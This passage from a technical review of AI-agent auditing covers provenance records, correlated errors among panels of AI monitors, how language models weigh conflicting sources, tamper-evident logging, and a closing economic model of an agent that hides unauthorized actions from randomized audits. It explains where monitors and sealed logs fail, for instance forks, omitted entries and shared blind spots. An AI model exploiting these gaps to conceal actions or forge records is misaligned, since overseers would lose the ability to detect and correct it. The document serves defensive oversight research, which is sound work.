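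PROV also has a relation called *acted on behalf of*. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that following these links reconstructs the whole chain of delegation behind an action. For the production delete, the chain ends at the shared account.

The graph doesn't show how strongly the records' errors are correlated. For example, two logs that share a clock may have almost identical errors about when a command ran but nearly independent errors about whether it ran at all.

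### Capturing provenance

An operating system can record provenance without help from the harness. Its kernel, the core program that controls access to hardware and data, handles every request to start a process, open a file or connect to a network. A recorder in the kernel can turn each request into a link in a graph. If an agent's command starts a database client, the recorder can link the harness to the client and the client to its network connection. If the database server also logs the address and port of each connection, an investigator can check whether the production delete arrived through one of the harness's connections. The check could show whether the agent was responsible even if the harness log omitted the call, provided that the recorder lost nothing and covered every machine the agent used.

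Kernel records are often too coarse, however. If a process reads 200 files and then writes one, the records don't show which of the 200 affected the result. A harness that handles many tasks in one long-running process creates the same ambiguity. Recorders can also lose events under load, as Linux Audit did in the quadcopter tests, and an administrator can switch them off.

Provenance systems inside the harness capture more of the meaning. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends PROV with types for AI agents, tool runs, prompts, model calls and responses. Developers add a one-line marker to each tool function and wrap the connection to the model in recording code. The system then links every tool run to its inputs and outputs, and to the model calls behind it.

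They applied this to a metal 3D-printing process in development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an AI agent chooses the settings for each layer based partly on its earlier choices. One wrong choice can affect many later layers, and the graph lets a user trace it back to the prompt and data behind it. But a tool without the marker may go unrecorded, and because the recording code runs on the harness side, the graph makes the harness's account easier to follow without adding an independent record.

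The size of provenance graphs is another difficulty. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a task with dozens of calls, several sub-agents and thousands of retrieved documents produces a graph that takes substantial resources to query while the agent is running. The paper suggests keeping full provenance for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

### False and missing provenance

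Provenance records can be wrong too. A harness that fails to log a call may also fail to record where its data came from, and a writer who wants two records to look independent can leave out the link between them.

In PROV, a *bundle* is a named set of provenance statements that has its own provenance, so a reader can see who described a record's origin, and when. This helps when several parties give different accounts. But the statements about the bundle's provenance can also be false, so the reader eventually has to rely on a writer whose independence is supported in some other way.

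Another response is to protect the graph against later changes. *NovaFabric* (2026) combines PROV-style links between an agent's steps with cryptographically sealed records, so that nobody can alter the history unnoticed. Such protection is still unusual, and *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 71 works, found little reporting of it. A seal can't correct a link that was false when the harness wrote it, or supply one that the harness never recorded.

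The most useful replies use evidence from outside the provenance graph. An investigator can compare the harness's provenance with the kernel's, or look for shared mistakes, which can reveal a common origin even when no provenance was recorded. A recorded link between two logs is good evidence that they are dependent, since few writers would gain by inventing one, but a missing link is weak evidence of independence. A cautious reader should therefore treat records of unknown origin as possible copies.

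Even accurate provenance can establish only some facts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between information that influenced an action and information that supports a claim. If an agent's memory wrongly lists a production table as a test table, that entry may explain why the agent deleted the table, but it is not evidence that the table was a test table. *AI Identity* (2026) adds that provenance can show where an agent came from and how developers built it, but not why it acts as it does.

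### Panels of AI monitors

Companies that don't trust a single AI monitor can compare the verdicts of several. But if all of them read the same harness log, their agreement is mainly evidence about what the log contains. If the log omits a deletion in production, even monitors with nothing else in common will probably all miss it. Comparing verdicts can correct errors in how monitors read the log, but only to the extent that the monitors make different errors.

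Language models make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

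After adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. When models graded other models' answers, they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor may therefore be least likely to notice the errors of an agent that runs on a similar model.

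Two studies from 2026 calculated the effective size of panels of AI judges.

| Panel | Task | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five open-weight models with two prompts each | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.56 | 1.4 |
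| Six frontier and five open-weight models | Choosing the better of two answers | 0.19 | 3.8 |

The nine-model result comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026). The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy or using the Dawid–Skene method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges across four data sets.

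Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed. But the effective number was also only 2.0 on a different task, choosing the better of two answers.

The other three rows come from Hossain and colleagues. The three frontier models (among the most capable at the time) came from different companies, and each was right 91–93% of the time. However, they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Frontier and open-weight models shared few errors, with a correlation of 0.07, which is why the mixed panel has the highest effective number. In a majority vote, the mixed panel was still slightly less accurate than the three frontier models, 91.5% against 93.3%, because the weaker models made more mistakes. On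 a second data set, about safety, the frontier models were less accurate and the mixed panel did best.

Gorbett and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they applied two kinds of simple classifier to the internal activations of 15 open-weight models. With one kind, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, the correlation also fell, but that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because the formula for joint errors includes the product *e*₁*e*₂, which remains even when the correlation is zero. A company choosing a second monitor should therefore consider its accuracy as well as its maker.

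Large panels of models can fail together more often than their pairwise correlations suggest. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems with checkable answers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model predicted 2.3% from the pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is imprecise because it rests on so few problems, but no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to any of the 17.

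When a majority vote among models is wrong, at least one model usually has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, while the majority was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A vote is also a poor way to combine monitors that search for problems, because one may find something real that the others miss. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five models looked for 24 known faults in tests of AI agents. Together they found 20, the best single model found 13, and at least three models agreed on only 11. Following up every model's findings would catch the most faults but would also produce more false alarms to check.

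None of these measurements shows how often AI monitors make the same mistakes when they read contradictory agent logs. A company can estimate this by testing its monitors on runs where it knows what happened. A monitor that is wrong 5% of the time would make only about five errors in 100 runs, so a reliable estimate needs many more runs.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that works without knowing the correct answers. A company asks each monitor, separately, to judge a claim and its opposite, such as "the agent deleted production rows" and "the agent did not delete production rows". If two monitors both accept both statements, they share an error. The check gives only a minimum for shared errors, because it misses cases where both monitors accept the false statement and reject the true one.

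Adding a monitor that works differently may help more than adding another language model. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a language model detected every case in which an agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases of corrupted context. A monitor that was not a language model detected every case of corrupted context. Fixed rules have equally sharp limits. The rule checker in *trajectory-judge* (2026) caught every fault of four types and none of two others. An extra rule caught all 50 faults of one of the missed types without flagging any clean test run, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original checker had passed.

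## How language models weigh sources that disagree

Provenance and track records help only if they affect the monitor's verdict. A language model may not recognize which source is more reliable, or it may recognize it and ignore the difference. It may also favor one source when the evidence doesn't settle which is right. The final answer alone can't show which of these happened, so researchers invent conflicting sources and change one detail at a time.

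### Exchanging two track records

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested 13 models on 500 short fictional scenarios. In one scenario, two observers disagree about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. In eight earlier cases with a verified outcome, one observer was right seven times and the other four times. In separate conversations, the model is asked which observer has the better record and which location the evidence supports. The researchers then swap the two track records, change nothing else, and ask both questions again.

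The exchange moves a model's choices by 100 percentage points if the model always sides with the observer who has the better record, and by 0 if the records make no difference. The second question has no official right answer. Under log-odds weighting, an observer who is right half the time gets zero weight, so a careful reader would usually change sides. But eight cases are a small sample, and each scenario also contains an older trusted record, so an effect somewhat below 100 need not be a mistake, though an effect of 0 is harder to defend.

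Another test varies when an event happened and where it appears in the text. A trusted record gives the state at 10:00, other messages report a different state at either 08:00 or 12:00, and the model has to judge the state at 14:00. A report about 08:00 is out of date, so the time should affect the model's judgment, but the order of the paragraphs should not.

The table gives results for the 300 most closely matched scenarios. It leaves out the two smallest models, which mostly failed to answer in the required format. A negative figure for text order means the model favoured whatever came last.

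| Model | Names the better source | Exchange of track records | Event time | Text order | Right once a trusted record gives the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 | 100.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 | 87.0 | 1.0 | 99.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 | 98.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 | 100.0% |
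| InternVL3.5-8B | 48.8% | 4.7 | 27.3 | 14.0 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 99.7% | 4.0 | 69.5 | −28.1 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 52.3 | −43.7 | 100.0% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 75.8% | 0.4 | 17.0 | 39.4 | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.2% | 0.3 | 32.2 | 20.8 | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 | 100.0% |

Qwen3.8-27B named the better source 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the track records did not shift its choices. GPT-6 Sol was equally good at naming the better source, and it changed its verdict every time the records were swapped. The swap shifted Claude Opus 4.7's choices by 33 points. Misreading the records doesn't explain the low figures. Even in scenarios where Qwen3.5-27B named the better source correctly both times, the swap shifted its choices by only 0.7 points.

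The models' settings may explain part of the spread. The Qwen and InternVL models ran without their step-by-step reasoning mode, while the commercial models ran on their providers' usual settings.

A model's choice of the better source is also weaker evidence than it seems, because some models rarely recognize a tie. When both observers had been right seven times out of eight, GPT-5.4 recognized the tie in only 4% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 in 32%, and Qwen3.5-27B in none. Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Sol recognized ties at least 99% of the time. A monitor that favors one of two equally reliable logs could give a confident verdict with no basis.

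When another trusted record gave the state at 14:00, every model in the table was right at least 96% of the time. The models therefore understood the scenarios well enough, and differed mainly in how they weighed unresolved evidence.

### Recent evidence and tool forecasts

Small, older open models also respond more to timing than to reliability. In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. Each model read a series of 16 risk measurements and a written summary that contradicted them, then had to predict whether the next value would be high or low.

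Most models did well when the more recent source was right. They did worse when the only clue was a source's reliability, which the researchers signalled by deleting half the numbers or by noting that the summary came from corrupted observations. In every setting, evidence near the end of the prompt tended to have more influence.

The models made the most errors when a forecasting tool contradicted the measurements. According to the prompt, the tool had analysed the same data. When the forecast came last, the Qwen3 and Gemma models followed it so often that their accuracy was sometimes close to zero. The prompt did not include the tool's accuracy, so relying on it was not absurd, but the measurements alone were enough to answer correctly. A monitor that receives an anomaly detector's score beside the raw log could make the same mistake, although newer and larger models may behave differently.

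### Repetition and shared origin

Zhang, Jiang and Lu also tested whether models distinguish independent reports from copies, using two messengers who passed on either the same original record or different ones. Separate records moved choices by 75 points for GPT-5.4, 42 for GPT-6 Sol and 27 for Claude Opus 4.7. Repeating one messenger's report should add nothing, and for most models it changed little. But it raised Claude Opus 4.7's support for the reported state by 17 points and lowered GPT-6 Sol's by 23.

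These effects depended on how the evidence was arranged. In scenarios that also varied reliability and quality, a separate origin moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70 points but GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7.

Older open models were much more easily swayed by repetition. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 of them two tables with different facts about an invented person, building or event. The models generally preferred a table from a government agency to one from a social media account. When the social media table appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it, even though both copies came from the same account. The repetition moved their answers by about 30 points on average.

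When a single table listed two social media accounts as its sources, the models still favored the government source. So repeating text swayed them much more than adding a second source did, which is a risk for any monitor that reads several copies of one log entry.

The invented scenarios also make the task easier than it would be in an investigation, because they include how often each observer was right and which original record each message came from. An investigator would often have to find this out first.

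### Reputation and stated accuracy

When a source has no track record, models may judge it by its type or popularity. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, 11 of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. They also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) compared how a source's popularity and reliability affect models' answers, using 132 real news websites. The researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as what share of Americans held a certain view in 1973, then told them that one of the websites gave a different figure and asked again. Across nearly 670,000 trials, the size of the change in a model's answer had a correlation of 0.07 with the website's popularity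 and 0.03 with its reliability. Both correlations are tiny on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match.

In some trials, the models first had to rate the website. Their ratings correlated at 0.41 with a combined score from several professional rating systems, so they partly misjudged the sources. How much they changed their answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they also failed to apply much of what they had just concluded. A correlation near 1 would be too much to expect, because a news site's general reliability is weak evidence about one old survey figure.

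A prompt can also state how accurate a source is. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, first gave models a multiple-choice question without a hint, then repeated it with a line that stated a source's accuracy and said the source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often a model that had been right switched to that option.

| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
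|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

GPT-5.4's behaviour isn't clearly the best, though it looks the most robust here. Without hints, the four models were right on only 43–59% of the questions, and they couldn't identify which of their answers were correct. A source that is right 90% of the time would be more reliable than any of them. Gemma's responses are therefore closer to sensible weighting than GPT-5.4's, which hardly depend on the stated accuracy. GPT-5.4 also barely reacted when Zhang, Jiang and Lu swapped track records, so this insensitivity may be a stable trait of the model. Qwen3-32B followed bad sources as readily as good ones.

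Some models also gave a lot of weight to a claim of expertise. When the line attributed the wrong option to "a subject expert", the models abandoned a correct answer 41% of the time (66% for Gemma), compared with 12.5% when it attributed the option to most people. The prompt gave no evidence of the expert's competence, and anyone who can write to a record can easily add such a claim.

### Noticing a flaw and ignoring it

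Models can also overlook what a flaw means, even when they can find it. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as how many customers a company keeps. In some versions, one source supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of uncertainty 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when a realistic one would be about 3.5 points wide.

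When the models reviewed that claim alone, they identified the specific flaw at least 95% of the time. But no model caught a subtler flaw in another scenario more than 23% of the time.

In the full chat, the models had to produce a single estimate. When the source with the flawed claim disagreed with all the others, impossible statistics increased its influence about three quarters as much as valid ones did. Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning included doubts about the impossible margin in only 15% of cases, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the source. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the margin suspicious but still decided to give the source significant weight.

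*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that a model can check a suggested answer, explicitly reject it and still let it determine the final answer. A monitor's written criticism of a log is therefore weak evidence that the monitor discounted the log. An operator can test whether it did by correcting the flaw it criticized and seeing whether the verdict changes.

### Prompts and training

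If a model already has the relevant facts, a different prompt may help it use them. Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested this on three Qwen models and all 500 scenarios. They added a passage just before the final question, using one of the following:

- irrelevant text of similar length
- the relevant facts about each source, restated in prose
- the same facts arranged by source and origin, as a ledger
- the ledger followed by a rule for weighing evidence

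Under the rule, the model should consider each source's history, the quality of its evidence, whether reports are independent and when events occurred. It should not treat repeated reports of the same evidence as independent support, or decide by text order alone. The rule doesn't identify the right answer. The table shows how far exchanging the track records moved each model's choices with this rule in place, in percentage points.

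| Addition to the prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Facts in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Ledger | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Ledger and rule | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts helped the two larger models, and the rule helped them much more. Arranging the facts as a ledger made little difference to this measure, although it helped both models distinguish shared from separate origins. All three models stayed at 100% accuracy when a trusted record settled the question.

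Some of the gain from the rule comes from the model following an instruction, since the rule tells it to consider track records. That is fine for an operator who wants the monitor to consider them. A bigger problem is that the rule doesn't work on every model. The 9B model still ignored track records, although the rule raised its sensitivity to separate origins from 36 to 58 points.

Even irrelevant text cut the influence of paragraph order from 42 to 16 points in Qwen3.5-27B but raised it from 17 to 35 points in Qwen3.5-9B. An operator therefore needs to test a new prompt on the model that will use it. The operator also needs facts to put in the ledger, and the researchers could supply these only because they had invented the scenarios.

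Other prompts have had mixed results. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that asking models to rate a source first raised the correlation with its real reliability, but only to 0.09. Asking them to update in a Bayesian way also made them more responsive to reliability, but they changed their answers too readily and so abandoned correct ones more often.

Pradhan and Goley gave models a checklist naming the exact statistical faults to look for. They conclude that such prompts only produce general scepticism, because every model that trusted impossible statistics less also trusted valid ones less. Their figures for two of the six models are more encouraging, because the checklist reduced reliance on impossible statistics more than on valid ones. On a scale from 0 (the model follows the other sources) to 1 (it follows the source in question), GPT-5.4's reliance fell by 0.22 for impossible statistics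 and 0.04 for valid ones, and Claude Opus 4.5's fell by 0.39 and 0.18. For three of the other models, the checklist increased reliance on valid statistics, but reliance on impossible ones also increased or barely changed.

Training may reduce the effect of repetition more than prompting alone. Schuster and colleagues first told models to assess credibility and disregard repetition. This helped but usually didn't restore the models' original preferences. They then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preferences. It also worked for types of source that were not in the training data, but the researchers tested it only on similar tables.

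### Newer models

Ashkinaze and colleagues compared matched pairs of older and newer models and found that the newer ones were better at accepting figures that brought them closer to the truth and at keeping answers that were already right. GPT-5 kept a correct answer 92% of the time when a website contradicted it, compared with 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But neither newer nor larger models were better at distinguishing reliable websites from unreliable ones.

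In Zhang, Jiang and Lu's experiment, swapping track records had an effect of 6 points for GPT-5.4 and 100 points for GPT-6 Sol. For three successive Qwen models of the same size, the effect was 0.7, 4.0 and 0.0 points.

The studies differ partly because they tested different knowledge. Ashkinaze and colleagues' models had to remember how reliable a real website was, while Zhang, Jiang and Lu stated each observer's record in the text. Better reasoning can help a model use a stated record, but can't supply a reputation it never learned. A monitor will more often have a stated record if its operator measures how reliable each log is and includes the results in the prompt. GPT-6 Sol's results show that a model can use such a record fully. The Qwen results show that a newer version of a model won't necessarily do so, at least with reasoning switched off.

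### When the evidence is insufficient

A model should also be able to report that the records don't settle the question. Schuster and colleagues tested a simple case with two contradictory tables, neither of which had a source. The prompt favoured neither table and included "Can't be answered" as an option. Eight of the 13 models assigned that option an average probability below 10%, and only one assigned it a probability above 50%.

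Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, tested eight models on 3,602 medical questions, each with two to four research abstracts. For some questions, the abstracts didn't address what was asked. For example, one question asked how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts covered only how prolactin affects sodium. On these questions, the models responded correctly 78% of the time on average, and 88% when the prompt told them that the evidence was insufficient and how to respond. With that prompt, six models scored between 96% and 100%, while Gemma 3 27B and its medical version scored only 56% and 53%.

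The models also understated disagreements. When asked to classify the evidence, they labeled 35% of real conflicts as differences that the study conditions could explain, and 30% of explainable differences as no conflict.

When studies really conflicted, the models tended to hedge. The benchmark includes these questions only if expert reviewers considered one conclusion clearly better supported, for example because it came from a randomized trial. Even when the prompt described the conflict and asked for a main conclusion, the models agreed with the reviewers only 4–34% of the time. In 69% of the failures, they did not choose a conclusion. Gemini 3.6 Flash did best and chose a conclusion more often, but in 42% of its failures it chose one that a study supported and the reviewers had not chosen.

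Some of this hedging may be reasonable, because experts can disagree about conflicting studies and could dispute the reviewers' choice. Most of the models also ran with little or no reasoning. But a verdict of "undecidable" is useful only if a monitor gives it in the right cases, and a model that hedges whenever sources conflict would also hedge when one record is clearly stronger.

In longer reports, models often fail to mention that their sources disagree. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B to write short reports from documents that disagreed on controversial topics. Another model split the reports into individual claims and compared each claim with every document. About half the claims were supported by one document and contradicted by another.

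Telling the models to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share by at most two percentage points, and the most detailed instructions raised it slightly for Qwen3-32B. This is partly because the measure counts "A reports X" and "B reports Y" as two contested claims, even though together they describe the disagreement fairly.

Pointing out specific conflicts to models improved their accuracy more than cautious instructions alone. Liu and colleagues had four models answer factual questions from search results, then showed each model which of its claims the documents disputed and let it answer again. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 percentage points. When a conflict was detected, the second attempt corrected 37–74% of wrong answers and made 2–4% of correct answers wrong.

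This method treats all documents as equally trustworthy, and sometimes the majority is wrong. One model was asked whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore and first answered correctly that only importing and selling gum are illegal. It changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing it was illegal too.

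## What tamper-evident logs prove

A monitor can reason well about a log and still reach the wrong verdict if someone altered the log before the monitor read it. A log is *tamper-evident* if a reader who checks it can detect such changes. However, even an unaltered log can be false or incomplete.

Suppose a configuration error in the database example labels the production connection "staging", so the harness logs the agent's production delete as a staging delete. If nobody alters the log afterwards, it has full integrity. It is also complete, since it contains every command, but one entry is false. If the harness instead fails to log the delete, every remaining entry is true and unaltered, but the log is incomplete.

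Digital signatures have the same limits. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. It shows which key signed a text, but not whether the text is right. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, designs signed records of people's decisions to restart a halted agent, and notes that a key holder can sign a malicious decision and the signature will still pass the check.

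### A chain of three entries

A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash. With a good function, nobody can find a second text with the same hash in any practical amount of time. In a *hash chain*, each entry also contains the hash of the entry before it. The hashes below are invented and have four characters, while hashes from SHA-256, a common function, have 64.

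| Entry | Text | Previous hash, stored in the entry | Hash of the whole entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Connected to the server | none | a41c |
| 2 | Deleted 400 rows in production | a41c | 7e09 |
| 3 | Closed the connection | 7e09 | c2d5 |

To check the log, a reader recalculates the hash of each entry and compares it with the one stored in the next entry. If someone changes entry 2 to "Deleted 40 rows in staging", its hash changes to 19b3, but entry 3 still contains 7e09, so the check fails. The check also fails if someone removes entry 2, because the hash stored in entry 3 doesn't match the hash of entry 1.

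A careful forger would also replace 7e09 with 19b3 in entry 3, which repairs the link and changes the hash of entry 3 to 5f88. Every link now matches, so the log passes the check. A computer can rewrite thousands of entries this way in seconds.

The forgery is detectable only if someone kept the original final hash, c2d5. That hash depends on entry 3, which contains the hash of entry 2, and so on back to the start, so changing any entry changes the final hash. A saved copy of the final hash is a *checkpoint*. Someone other than the operator must hold it, because an operator who holds both the log and the checkpoint can replace both. In Zhao et al.'s email case, the agent's log had valid signatures and an unbroken chain, but nobody outside the firm held a checkpoint, so the firm could have rewritten the log and signed it again.

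### Merkle trees and forward integrity

Checking one entry against a checkpoint can require reading every entry between them, which is slow and may expose private data. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The writer hashes each entry, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, called the root.

To prove that a tree of eight entries contains entry 3, the log's owner supplies entry 3 and three hashes: that of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The reader calculates the root from these and compares it with the checkpoint. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million entries contains about 20. Crosby and Wallach applied trees of this kind to tamper-evident logging in 2009.

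An intruder may also take over the machine that writes the log. A log has *forward integrity*, Bellare and Yee's 1997 term, if the intruder can't alter earlier entries without detection. A logging program can do this by using a secret key to calculate a code for each entry, then replacing the key with its hash and erasing the old one. An intruder who takes over at entry 500 finds key 500 but can't forge a code for entry 499, because recovering key 499 would mean reversing the hash function. An auditor who kept the first key elsewhere can recalculate every later key and check all the codes.

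From entry 500 onwards, the intruder can write anything and give it a valid code. Schneier and Kelsey described this limit in 1999 in their work on secure audit logs, and newer systems have it too.

### Which layer detects which change

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, combine these methods in a recorder for AI agents. It chains the entries and builds a Merkle tree over every 100 of them, a batch called an *epoch*. It then links the epochs by hashing each tree's root, *M*ₜ, together with the previous epoch's result:

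*R*ₜ = *H*(*M*ₜ, *R*ₜ₋₁)

The recorder publishes each *R*ₜ on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that the log's operator can't rewrite. This is called anchoring, and the published value is an outside checkpoint.

The researchers added one layer at a time and tested each version against four kinds of tampering on an artificial log of 10,000 events. The fourth kind was a *fork*, in which an operator keeps two histories with the same beginning and shows them to different readers. They tried each kind ten times, at eight positions spread evenly through the log and at each of the last two events. The table shows how many of the ten attempts each version detected.

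| Tampering | No chain | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and outside anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Deletion | 0 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Reordering | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fork | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

There were no false alarms. The chain missed changes to the final event because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle tree caught them because the recorder had already stored that event's hash when it closed the epoch. The researchers chose which positions to change, so nine out of ten is not a general detection rate. A random edit to this log would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the final event, but a forger may care most about that event.

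The first three rows make the chain and the trees look stronger than they are, because the edits in the test left the stored hashes unchanged, so the altered entries no longer matched them. An operator who recalculates all the hashes creates a second consistent history, called a fork, and only the outside anchor detected forks.

In the fork test, the researchers anchored the original history, recorded the false one separately, and compared the two sets of roots. Every forked epoch's root differed from the anchored one. An operator might show a customer a log in which a person approved the production delete, and show an insurer a log with no delete. Both logs would pass every internal check, but at most one could match the published root. The match shows which history the operator committed to at the time, though that history could still be false.

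A public blockchain is useful when the parties have not agreed on anyone neutral. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Two companies that already agree on an auditor may find a timestamping service or a shared public log cheaper and simpler. The researchers estimate that using a blockchain costs $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. Only hashes are stored there, so if a company loses the log entries, the blockchain can prove that a log existed but can't restore its contents.

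### Why a sealed log can still leave things out

An agent's own log can't support a claim that every action followed a policy, because the agent may have left out a violation. Zhao et al. prove that this holds even when the log's entries are protected by signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints.

If an agent sends a forbidden email and never logs it, the log has the same entries as if the agent had never sent it. The hashes, signature and checkpoint are also the same, so the log passes verification. Only an independent record could reveal the email.

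Numbering the entries doesn't solve this problem. A missing number shows that someone removed an entry after the recorder numbered it, but an action that never reached the recorder has no number. Bindschaedler and colleagues accordingly say their system does not try to guarantee completeness. Dai and colleagues showed that the problem also occurs outside proofs, using a harness that sealed its own false records.

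Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls inside protected hardware that can prove which code it is running. An outsider could then check that the gateway's code was the published version, instead of trusting the operator not to have disabled the recording. They have not built this, and the check would still depend on the security of the hardware's keys.

### What sealing still achieves

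A company may want a sealed log only to stop people from altering records after an incident. Sealing suits this purpose well. If an agent performs one action per second and the recorder anchors the log every 100 events, each entry can be altered undetected for at most about 100 seconds. If it anchors every 1,000 events, the window is about 17 minutes.

In the database example, the colleague notices the missing rows in the evening. By then, the afternoon's entries would have been anchored for hours. A vendor who wanted to hide a dropped call, or an engineer who wanted to blame the agent, would have needed to falsify the log before anyone knew there would be a dispute. They would have more time to do so if the blockchain were unavailable or the operator delayed an anchor on purpose, so someone independent of the operator has to watch for late anchors.

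An anchored log can also change the estimated probability that the agent was responsible. In the earlier calculation, that probability was about 2.3%, assuming a 20% chance that someone had concealed a delete by the agent. If half of that 20% was the risk of a later edit, an anchored log would remove that half and lower the probability to about 1.3%. The other half would remain, because it comes from entries that the harness omitted or falsified when it wrote the log.

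### Audits of an agent that can hide evidence

An agent that expects an audit may change what it does and how well it hides its actions. Gans and Holden study this with an economic model in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026). The agent chooses between an authorized and an unauthorized action, and decides how much effort to put into concealment. The provider chooses how often to audit and how heavily to penalize violations in the agent's training objective.

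The argument starts from Gary Becker's 1968 analysis of crime, in which a penalty deters when its size multiplied by the chance of receiving it exceeds the gain from the crime. A severe penalty can therefore make up for rare inspections. Human offenders can pay only so much, but a provider can make the penalty in an AI agent's objective as large as it likes. The provider still has to rely on evidence that the agent may be able to alter.

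In a simplified version, let *g* be the gain from a violation compared with the authorized action, *c* the cost of concealment, *a* the probability of an audit, *d* the probability that an audit finds the violation, and *S* the penalty. A violation is then worth

*g* − *c* − *a* × *d* × *S*

and the agent commits it if the result is positive. Suppose the penalty is 20, and an audit always finds an open violation. Concealment costs 3 and reduces the chance of discovery in an audit to 20%. The table compares two agents, one that gains 4 from a violation and one that gains 10. All these numbers are invented.

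| Agent and choice | Value with audits 10% of the time | Value with audits 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of 4, open violation | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| Gain of 4, concealed violation | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Gain of 10, open violation | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Gain of 10, concealed violation | 6.6 | 5.8 |

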